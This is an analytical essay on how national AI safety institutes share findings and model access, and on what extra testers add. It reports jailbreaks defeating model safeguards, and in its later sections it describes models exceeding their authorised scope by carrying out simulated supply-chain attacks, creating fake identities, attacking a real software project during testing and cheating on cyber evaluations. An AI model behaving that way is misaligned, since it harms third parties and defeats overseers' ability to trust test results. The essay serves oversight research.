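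Calling the arrangement voluntary does little to answer her objection. The September request left the companies to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which summarised Politico's report. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would give developers more certainty, and it could specify when allied institutes get to test a model.

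The October reversal restored British access without creating any such process. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether it would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the safeguards he announced that day. If the White House makes the same request again, UK AISI will have no more power to insist on access than it had in September.

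## The case for sharing methods widely and unreleased models narrowly

The September dispute was about access to models, but institutes also hold software, test questions, forecasts and findings. Anyone who wants to share methods widely and models narrowly has to decide which of these to share with every member of the Network.

Lara Thurnherr of King's College London worked out this position in detail in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). At their first meeting, the Network's members committed to share tools, research and test results with each other "as appropriate". Thurnherr proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what is appropriate.

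### Two questions and three tiers

Thurnherr starts with information that would be worth sharing because it would build trust between institutes, help them agree or save them work. The institute that holds it then answers two questions:

1. Is any of it proprietary or commercially sensitive?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI, or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities.

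On this basis she sorted the main kinds of information into three tiers:

| Thurnherr's name for the tier | What belongs in it | What the institute does |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from setting up and running an institute; standards for evaluations and for managing risk; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident | Shares it by default |
| "Gray Area" | Unfinished research; risk estimates and forecasts of what models will be able to do; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests after release; results of tests before release, once the model is out | Decides case by case |
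| "High Trust" | Results of tests before release, while the model is still unreleased; access to the model; weights, private datasets and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withholds it from the Network but may tell an ally |

Detailed methods are riskier to share than evaluation standards. A standard sets out which models to test and what to look for. A detailed method can include the test tasks and the techniques that bring out a dangerous ability, so someone who stole it could use it to get dangerous help from a model. Risk estimates are in the middle tier for a similar reason. An estimate that a model would be good for a particular crime may motivate a criminal to steal the model.

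The amount of detail matters too. A full report of a break-in at a developer could show the next attacker where the company is weak, but Thurnherr thinks institutes might be able to share a less detailed version. She also admits that her categories are broad and expects that splitting them would leave fewer unclear cases.

### A flaw discovered a week before launch

Suppose UK AISI is testing a model a week before launch and finds a way around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with a biological weapon. The institute tells the developer at once.

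On that day, the answer to both of Thurnherr's questions is yes, because the finding concerns a secret product and a description of the attack would help attackers. UK AISI therefore doesn't tell the other Network members about the finding. It could tell CAISI if its agreement with the developer allows this. It could also keep sharing its general standards for testing safeguards, which don't depend on this model.

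Three days later the developer fixes the flaw, and UK AISI confirms that the attack no longer works. A leak would now do less harm, although the same attack might work on other companies' models. But the model is still unreleased, and even a short message about the fix could reveal to competitors that a launch is near, so the other members still hear nothing.

After the release, the finding moves to the middle tier. UK AISI could reasonably tell the members what kind of flaw it found, how serious it was and whether the fix worked, but not share the exact prompts. A Japanese or Korean team could then look for the same flaw in other models. UK AISI would be wise to ask the developer first, because Thurnherr warns that sharing results without the developer's agreement could damage their relationship even after release.

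The framework works less well if the repair fails and the developer launches anyway. Thurnherr's questions cover the harm a leak could do, but not the harm of leaving other governments uninformed. Events in October 2026 made that second harm easy to picture. Governments and companies around the world shut down websites that month after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A sensible exception would let an institute warn every member before launch about a serious flaw the developer has not repaired. The institute could tell members what to protect without explaining how the attack works.

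### Why developers' trust matters

Thurnherr argues for caution mainly because the institutes need developers to cooperate. If a developer thinks an institute has mishandled its secrets or shared them too widely, it may stop volunteering information. An institute without legal powers can't require disclosure, and it may not know what to ask for. Work on common standards would also become harder. Even the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024 were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

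Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) likewise argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that developers might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they know that institutes will share test results with each other. This is plausible, but neither they nor Thurnherr gives an example of a developer that withdrew for this reason.

In an early case of sharing between allies, UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024 and shared its result with the American institute, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. This did not deter Anthropic, which signed its own agreement with the American institute that August. Its co-founder Jack Clark said he was looking forward to a test of the next model. But the result went to only one close partner, which Thurnherr's framework allows, so the case is weak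 evidence of how Anthropic would react if ten governments got the result. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote at the time that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which suggests he would have been less keen on a wider group.

Developers also have reason to care who receives a finding. News of a flaw that a developer disclosed voluntarily in London could reach the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, Alex Petropoulos wrote that this double role could make it harder for the AI Office to win companies' trust.

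An institute can earn trust by being competent as well as discreet. Some developers told Petropoulos's organisation that they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. An institute that finds flaws a company would have missed gives that company a reason to come back, even if the institute occasionally shares more than the company would like.

### What shared methods save, and what they risk

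Both the American and the British institutes had limited capacity when Thurnherr wrote. If they share their research plans, methods and software early, other members don't have to rebuild them and can add something new. She also expects that under common standards, developers would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest requirements.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) similarly argues that it would often be prohibitively expensive for a developer to prove its product safe by a different measure in each of ten jurisdictions. Microsoft, which would save money if governments agreed on one set of measures, helped fund the study. CSIS advised the Network to begin with a few achievable projects and then develop a common approach to testing, partly because the law may limit what institutes can tell each other about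 models. The Network has largely followed this advice.

Thurnherr gives three warnings about sharing too much:

- Preparing information for others takes time and money.
- Institutes may all end up doing the same research. In a young field some duplication is useful, because several teams should scrutinise important results and methods.
- Once an institute has shared a strategy with several others, it may find it harder to change course.

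She left these problems out of her framework, and I think this is its biggest gap, because the last two apply especially to material she would share by default. Evaluation software, for instance, easily passes both of her questions, yet institutes that all use the same software can miss the same flaws in a model. Members could reduce this risk by sharing software and standards while each writes some of its own test tasks.

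Sharing work can also make institutes too dependent on each other. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned in *Safer together* that members who specialise could lose a lot if political changes end their cooperation. If only one institute can test for biological risks, for example, the others need enough knowledge to take over.

### Where other proposals agree and differ

Adan and colleagues list several of the same low-risk items as Thurnherr: lessons from running an institute, evaluation standards, software and incident definitions. They adapted their list from her paper before she published it, and she thanks two of them for feedback, so the overlap is not independent support for her view.

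They are somewhat keener on sharing results than she is. They argue that shared results could let an institute without access to a model learn about its risks without repeating the work. They want secure channels for sharing results, like those that financial intelligence units use to exchange information, and perhaps later a central clearing house.

Their other addition is to sort the recipients as well as the information. They propose three levels of membership:

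- core members, which have an established institute and strong cybersecurity, can vote and see everything that the Network shares;
- associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, see selected material and join working groups;
- observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, take part in particular projects.

Thurnherr's framework has no membership levels within the Network, so sensitive information is shared either with all members or privately between allies. Membership levels would allow something in between. Adan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that only institutes whose governments already share intelligence should exchange methods for testing national security risks. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US would presumably qualify.

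Adan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Thurnherr's on unreleased models. They see three benefits in giving the Network access: more institutes could test the models, developers could deal with the institutes through one arrangement, and countries' rules might become more consistent. But they advised against it for now because the information is too sensitive, perhaps even for some core members, and because both the developers and the two leading institutes probably prefer to deal with each other directly.

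They also note that the Network has no power over developers, whereas companies based in Britain or the US have reason to please their own governments. But the quality of UK AISI's work better explains why OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, gave it models, and a Canadian or Japanese institute could earn access the same way. A policy of sharing models narrowly should therefore set conditions that other institutes can meet, instead of permanently limiting access to two named institutes.

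Writing in 2024, when most of the institutes were new, Petropoulos mainly described them. He proposed no rule for sharing, but he saw British and American cooperation on evaluations as a sign that governments could work together. He differs from the others mainly on Europe, where he suggested that the AI Office should concentrate on enforcing the law and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. Developers might be more comfortable with such a body receiving their test results, provided it didn't have to pass them to the regulator.

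### Testing once and sharing the result

Another way to limit access is to have one organisation test the model and send the results to many governments. Scale AI, an American company that tests AI models, announced such a plan with the US AI Safety Institute. Scale and the institute would design the tests together, and Scale would run them. The developer could then choose to share the results with institutes across the Network. Governments would not each have to build their own testing facilities, and the developer would give its model to one outside organisation instead of ten.

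The developer itself decides to share the results, so no institute has to break a commercial confidence. This deals with most of Thurnherr's first question but not her second, since a result about weapons or hacking could still be dangerous if it leaked. Scale mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects in its announcement, and most results in those areas would be less sensitive.

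A developer could share a good result and keep a bad one to itself, so institutes that rely on these reports should ask it to commit, before the test starts, to sharing the result either way.

The Future Society described a version in which a government does the testing. One member's institute would evaluate the model, and the others would recognise its evaluation as credible. The developer could not hide a bad result from that institute, but the members would still have to agree on when to share it with the others and in how much detail.

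Both versions save money by skipping a second test, so no other team has a chance to catch what the first one missed. If the only tester fails to bring out a dangerous ability, ten governments get the same false reassurance. Testing once makes the most sense for cheap, standard tests that the tester can document fully, and the least sense for red teaming, where the result depends heavily on who does the testing.

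### What has changed since Thurnherr wrote

Thurnherr expected to adapt her framework often, noting that the British and American institutes might lose their information advantage, that the Network's structure and membership might change, and that institutes might gain more power to make companies share information. The two institutes' information advantage is already less secure, since the White House's request in September 2026 showed that even UK AISI can lose early access to a model.

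In her March 2025 paper, Thurnherr assumed that both institutes would benefit from building consensus in the Network. That June, the Trump administration told the newly renamed CAISI to assess American and "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. CAISI may now see less benefit in building consensus, and if so, it will probably withhold more of the information that she would leave to case-by-case decisions.

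The Network still has the same ten members, but what they share may soon reach a wider group. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026) proposed linking the institutes' work with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. Standards and definitions would be suitable to share this way, but members would have to be more careful with detailed methods and results.

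The British government also promised UK AISI a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times. The institute now needs less help from other members with its own research, but it can afford to prepare more tools and guidance for them.

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. But on 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If this requirement becomes enforceable, the US government will no longer depend on developers' goodwill to learn about break-ins, and will have less reason to withhold reports from its allies for fear of upsetting companies. A leaked report could still help attackers, so the wider Network should probably get only the less detailed version that Thurnherr suggested.

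## What an additional institute finds, and what it costs in time and staff

Nobody has measured how many dangers another institute would find that earlier testers had missed, and people who disagree about wider testing often have different hunches about it. A short calculation with assumed numbers shows what the answer depends on. The American and British institutes have tested enough of the same models since 2024 to give some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

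### Detection and false alarms

Suppose an unreleased model has a dangerous flaw, and any one institute has a probability p of finding it in the time available. If n institutes work independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.4, one institute finds the flaw 40% of the time, two institutes 64% and three 78%.

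Real institutes can share blind spots, for instance because they use the same software. Suppose that with probability b a common cause of this kind gives every institute the same outcome, so that they all find the flaw or all miss it, and that otherwise they work independently. The chance of detection is then:

bp + (1 − b)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

With b at 0.5, two institutes find the flaw 52% of the time and three find it 59% of the time. Adding more institutes cannot raise this above 70%, because half the time the others only repeat the first institute's result, and 60% of those results are misses.

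| Institutes | Flaw found, fully independent (p = 0.4) | Flaw found, shared blind spots (p = 0.4, b = 0.5) | Hard flaw found, shared blind spots (p = 0.1, b = 0.5) | At least one false alarm (5% each, independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 59% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% | 38% | 40% |

These numbers are all assumed, but the pattern holds across a wide range of values. Most of the benefit for fairly easy flaws comes from the second and third institutes, while for hard flaws ten institutes do almost four times as well as one. The case for a large group is therefore strongest for flaws that are hard to find but that each member still has a real chance of finding. A new institute with a handful of staff might have almost no chance of finding such a flaw, and would then add almost nothing.

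Governments can also improve the testing at one institute instead of adding another. If more time or better staff raised a single institute's chance of finding a problem from 40% to 52%, that would help as much as adding a second institute.

An institute can also report a danger that isn't there, for example because its grading software marks a harmless answer as harmful. If each institute does this in 5% of tests, ten institutes raise at least one false alarm in 40% of cases. Someone then has to investigate, which delays the launch.

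Requiring two institutes to agree before anyone acts would miss too many real flaws to be worthwhile. With three independent institutes and p at 0.4, at least two find the flaw only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for one institute working alone. It makes more sense for the developer to rerun the test. This is quick for a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), which either works again or doesn't, but another team might need weeks to check a judgement such as "this model would be a real help to someone building a weapon".

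Shared tools make false alarms rarer but more convincing. With b at 0.5, ten institutes raise at least one false alarm in about 23% of cases instead of 40%. But in one test in forty, all ten make the same mistake, and a government that received ten matching reports would probably believe them.

### The 2024 evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The best public evidence on what a second institute adds dates from late 2024, when US AISI (since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Both models are long out of date, but readers can still compare the two institutes' published results for each model.

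Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and how to interpret the results. They gave the developers their first findings before launch. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four areas. The table gives the main results, with the score of the best older model in brackets.

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
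| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions. Below human experts on most sets, slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when the model had software tools | Results not published |
| Cyber | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5% (35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: solved 90% at the easiest level (82%) and 36% at "apprentice" level (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Nine machine-learning tasks: 57% of the way from a simple baseline to the best human score (46%) | 66% on software engineering (64%), 47% on general reasoning (35%) |
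| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks got answers to most harmful requests | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

The new model scored slightly below the best older one in US AISI's cyber tests and slightly above it in UK AISI's. The institutes used different tasks, and both warned that small differences may fall within the margin of error, so the disagreement doesn't show that either institute missed something. UK AISI also had experts work alongside the model on three tasks, giving it hints or stepping in when it got stuck, to find out how much human help it needed, which automated scoring can't measure.

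The two institutes overlapped most on safeguards, where both used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and both concluded that people could get past the model's defences. UK AISI's result was more specific because it tested the new version of Claude with an unchanged jailbreak that it had developed against the previous one. US AISI and UK AISI wrote in their full technical report that the model complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. This showed Anthropic that its upgrade had not fixed a known weakness. But either institute's test would have shown that the safeguards were weak, so the second test mostly confirmed the first.

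The o1 evaluation comes closer to one institute finding what the other missed. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. On the same 40 public cyber challenges as before, US AISI found that o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best older model. o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

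UK AISI saw no such gain. On the easiest of its 47 challenges, o1 solved 79% and the best older model 90%. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, there was no challenge that only o1 could solve. (For apprentice-level challenges, the technical report has two different scores for o1, 46% and 36%. The best older model scored 46%, so neither figure is an improvement.)

The British results alone suggested that o1 was no better at hacking than models already on the market, while the American results suggested that it was better in at least one speciality. Its lead in the American tests was ten percentage points on 40 challenges, which could still be luck, since the standard error on each score was about eight points.

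If the gain was real, it came from using a different set of challenges, which did not require a second institute. The American challenges came from hacking competitions with a cryptography category, while UK AISI sorted its own by skills such as network operations. UK AISI could have run the American set too, since it was public, but US AISI could not have run the 32 private British challenges unless UK AISI had shared them. An additional institute therefore adds most when it brings tests that nobody else has.

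The o1 evaluation also shows how institutes can come to share blind spots. US AISI rebuilt its cyber challenges to run on agents based on Inspect, the British software. Both institutes used the same simple design, in which the model proposes a step, the software carries it out, then the model sees the result and proposes another. They also received the same early version of o1, which had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both adjusted their software to cope, but acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many tests. If the design suited o1 badly, both institutes underestimated the model for the same reason. The published error bars don't cover this possibility, so for tests of what a model can do, b is probably well above zero even when the tasks are different.

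### What CAISI and UK AISI have found since 2025

Finding and fixing flaws in safeguards has since become a large part of both institutes' work with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work publicly on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Under some conditions, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work it produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

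UK AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 through both releases that summer. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to them by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining the software that monitors for dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. An attacker developing a way through them would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

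The two institutes found entirely different flaws in the same product because CAISI was looking at computer security and UK AISI at biology. This is good evidence that both were worth having, but it doesn't show that one caught the other's mistakes. In the calculation, each had a p close to zero for the flaws that the other found. A single institute with both teams might have found all of them. UK AISI has cyber specialists, and could presumably have covered product security with enough staff and OpenAI's agreement.

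The timing of tests also matters. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system worked, but it red teamed the released version. OpenAI's quick repair shows that a developer can sometimes fix a flaw just as well after launch. Other problems need more time. UK AISI and OpenAI went through many rounds of attack and repair, some on prototypes that customers never saw. eWeek made a similar point when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

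Developers also use outside testers other than institutes. OpenAI had 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attack ChatGPT Agent as well. VentureBeat reported that they submitted 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI therefore had to assess about seven submissions for each one that exceeded a threshold. A developer can hire testers like these instead of adding another institute, and so avoid giving another government access.

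Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for attempts to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five groups of findings, some from before release and some from after. Anthropic patched the weaknesses in one group and improved its detection or filtering in response to two others. After one jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address a whole class of weaknesses. At the time of publication, it was still using the most recent finding to make improvements.

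Anthropic credited these findings to "government red-teamers" without specifying which institute found which, so we can't tell how much the institutes' findings overlapped. Someone deciding on a third or fourth tester most needs to know this, because another tester would add little if both institutes found the same weaknesses, but there are probably many more to find if their findings hardly overlapped.

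Developers could publish this overlap without revealing how any attack works. Ecologists use the same kind of information to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, return later, and count how many of the second catch already have marks. If two institutes each find 40 flaws and have 16 in common, a first estimate of the total is 40 × 40 ÷ 16, or 100. If they have 28 in common, the estimate is 57. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, because the institutes then agree more often than independent testers would. A lower bound on the flaws that remain would still be far more useful than a list that doesn't show which institute found each flaw.

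In 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its reports while UK AISI continued, which left the public evidence lopsided. In May, The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of the newest version of ChatGPT. UK AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Only Claude Mythos had completed the simulation before.

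The two institutes still test together. In July 2026 they published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. That result is about a foreign competitor, so it doesn't help anyone judge what a second tester adds for an unreleased American model.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best recent example of an institute and a developer reaching different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at launch on 3 September, described Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Astra also got about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against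 Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Socket pointed out that OpenAI's system card also described independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities, and that the launch announcement left these out.

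The two sets of results can both be correct, because a model can respect its limits in one company's tests and break them in a simulation with different incentives. But a reader would not have guessed from the 0% figure that Astra did worse than its predecessors in any test of staying within its limits. Outside testing is useful here because it uses situations the developer didn't choose.

UK AISI probably looked for this behaviour because Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in a similar way during the institute's own tests in July. It seems to have applied what it learned from one company's model to another's. OpenAI could not have learned this by testing only its own models. This is a strong argument for institutes that test models from several developers, but it doesn't require many institutes. A single institute that tests every leading model is more likely to make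 the connection than ten that each test one company's models.

It is harder to say what OpenAI changed as a result. It launched Astra with monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model operates tools for outside users. This should catch some of what UK AISI saw, but OpenAI said it developed the system from its own internal use of Astra. On 9 September, it added to the system card that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It did not credit a particular tester with the change.

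Private organisations also tested Astra before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had an agent rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. With a version of Astra that had its refusals removed, the agent reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% with Sol. On another SecureBio biology test, Astra scored 62% and Sol 68%. Irregular, a security company, took part in the hacking tests. A government that wants a wider range of expertise before release could ask developers to use more testers like these. But the government would then depend on what developers chose to publish, which is one reason to prefer an institute.

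### Time before release

In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had what they called a "limited period" of access to each model. They expected real users to later discover techniques they had missed, and thought longer tests with more resources would allow clearer conclusions. UK AISI said it could not establish the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time it had.

Two teams that each have a short testing period will both find the easy flaws and run out of time before the hard ones. If a developer can spare four weeks of access in total, it may get more from giving one good institute all four than from giving two institutes two weeks each. Parallel testing avoids this choice, because two institutes can use the same four weeks.

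When institutes test in parallel, the launch has to wait only for the slowest one, but each additional institute makes a delay more likely. If each has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two institutes and 35% with ten. A developer that promised to wait for ten reports would miss its launch date about two times in three. The obvious solution is a common deadline after which the developer may launch with whatever reports it has, unless an institute has found something serious.

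Developers and institutes can avoid much of the delay by not tying the tests to a launch. OpenAI and UK AISI had an ongoing collaboration from May to August 2025, and OpenAI concluded that such arrangements can produce more than one-off pre-release evaluations do. An institute that already knows the system can start testing a new version immediately. But this kind of access takes much more of the developer's attention, so it is difficult to offer to many governments.

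### What each institute asks of a developer

OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week during the 2025 work. OpenAI built custom versions of its systems for the testers and gave them models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off certain protections so that testers could examine others, and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. Anthropic communicated with testers daily during critical phases and held frequent technical sessions. It also gave them documentation of its safeguards and live access to its classifiers' scores.

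A developer can write the documentation once and give it to every institute it trusts, and it can often reuse a test version too. But each additional institute requires more meetings, custom configurations and replies to vulnerability reports. This work takes up the time of the engineers who have to repair the flaws.

Many of the additional reports will be duplicates. If there are 100 flaws of the kind in the calculation, with p at 0.4 and b at 0.5, the first institute reports 40 of them. The second also reports 40, but the developer already knows about 28 of those. The third reports 40 and adds about seven new ones. The developer still has to read every report carefully enough to tell whether it is a duplicate. A shared system for submitting reports would help, since institutes could check whether someone had already reported a flaw. They would have to do their own testing before looking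 at other reports, or they would all start from the same ideas.

The worse danger is that new institutes weaken the existing ones. Suppose that when a second institute joins, each gets less time from the developer's engineers, and p falls from 0.4 to 0.3 for both. With b at 0.5, the two together find a flaw 40.5% of the time, compared with 40% for one well-supported institute alone. The developer would be dealing with twice as many testers for almost no gain. Supporters of wider testing need to explain where the extra support will come from, and the developer is the only realistic source. Large companies can afford more engineers for this work, but under voluntary agreements they don't have to hire any.

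Generous access can also make testers' searches more alike. Anthropic found that its documentation helped teams concentrate on the most promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses", but three institutes that start from the same documentation will probably search the same areas. A developer with several testers could withhold the documentation from one team, which would work more slowly but have a better chance of looking somewhere new.

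### Staff, computing and budgets

UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. Few people can both attack AI systems and judge whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, and technology companies compete for them. A committee of British MPs concluded in November that UK AISI's work depends on access to talent as well as on developers' cooperation, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If new institutes recruit from the same small group, they may increase n but lower p at other institutes.

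UK AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, while CAISI has $10 million a year. The British government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, The Straits Times reported, which is nearly two years of funding at the existing rate. The increase is about 16 times CAISI's annual budget at The Indian Express's exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

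Ten institutes as large as UK AISI would cost about £660 million a year. Ten the size of CAISI would cost $100 million, but CAISI can draw on the rest of the American government. Cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, reviewed the records of the o1 tests. A new institute in a smaller country might have neither the money nor the colleagues. (The totals also overstate what testing costs, because UK AISI spends money on other things too. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment research projects.)

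The cost per new flaw rises quickly as institutes are added. If every institute spends the same amount on a model, and p is 0.4 and b is 0.5, each new flaw costs the second institute 3.3 times as much to find as it costs the first, the third 5.6 times as much, and the tenth about 200 times as much. Even that might be worth paying to find a flaw that could help someone cause mass deaths. But spending the same money on a kind of test that no existing institute runs would probably find more flaws.

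Each additional institute also adds computing costs, at least if it runs its own tests. In 2024 the two institutes spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and they admitted that this might have made the models look weaker than they were. UK AISI has since found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes how capable it appears and how difficult a task it can solve. An institute that can't afford large runs could therefore wrongly reassure its government. UK AISI has released free software, optstop, that stops a test once the estimates are precise enough, which leaves more computing for the uncertain cases.

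People then have to check what the agents did. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score alone doesn't prove that a model has a skill. UK AISI shares software that picks out suspicious passages, but a person still has to decide what they mean.

Each institute also needs a secure place to run dangerous models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI had to investigate, publish its findings and change its security, and in October it said that work remained. A new institute could adopt many of these precautions without first having an incident of its own, because UK AISI has published parts of the software and engineering guidance behind its tests. It would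 still have to build its own test environment, hire people to monitor it, and convince developers that it was safe.

Sharing software saves each new institute months of work, but it also raises b. When p is 0.4, a second institute adds 12 percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw if b is 0.5, but only about 7 if b is 0.7. A new institute that takes all its tools and tests from the London institute will need little time or staff to set up, but it will mostly find flaws that the London institute has already found.

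## Whether results from different institutes can be compared

In 2024, the American and British institutes reported different results for o1's hacking ability, and readers could not tell whether the institutes disagreed about the model or had measured different things. A government that receives reports from several institutes will often face this problem. The Network has run three joint testing exercises to study it, and its July 2026 guidance draws on that work.

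### Why scores differ

Two competent teams can score the same model differently for several reasons:

- Version: the teams may not have the same copy of the model. Even after release, the companies that host a model may compress it to save money, which can make it less capable.
- Prompts: clearer instructions or a few worked examples can raise a score.
- Tools and settings: testers choose which software an agent may use and how much text it may produce. They also set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.
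- Attempts: a model that solves a task one time in five has a 20% chance with one attempt and an 89% chance of at least one success in ten.
- Grading: people disagree about what counts as harmful, and a model that grades answers makes mistakes of its own.
- Translation: a prompt can lose its point in another language, or the model may understand it less well.

The three exercises put numbers on most of these.

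| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Tests | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
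| US took part | Yes | No | No |

The US seems to have joined only the pilot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts it as absent only from the third exercise, but the report on the second exercise lists nine participants without the US. The US did contribute technically to the third exercise, whose hacking tests used CAISI's version of one set of tasks.

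By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise by the whole Network. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a smaller follow-up by Singapore and Korea on how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee.

### The pilot and a score that rose by six points

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

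The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the testing software's limit on answer length and the way it picked the final answer out of the text. A model that reasons step by step writes out its working first, so a correct solution can be marked wrong if the software cuts the model off too early or looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

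The original gap between Singapore's and the US's results was 13 times the American margin of error of half a percentage point. Such a margin covers chance variation within one team's setup but not a fault in the setup. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A second institute can therefore help check the first one's test as well as the model.

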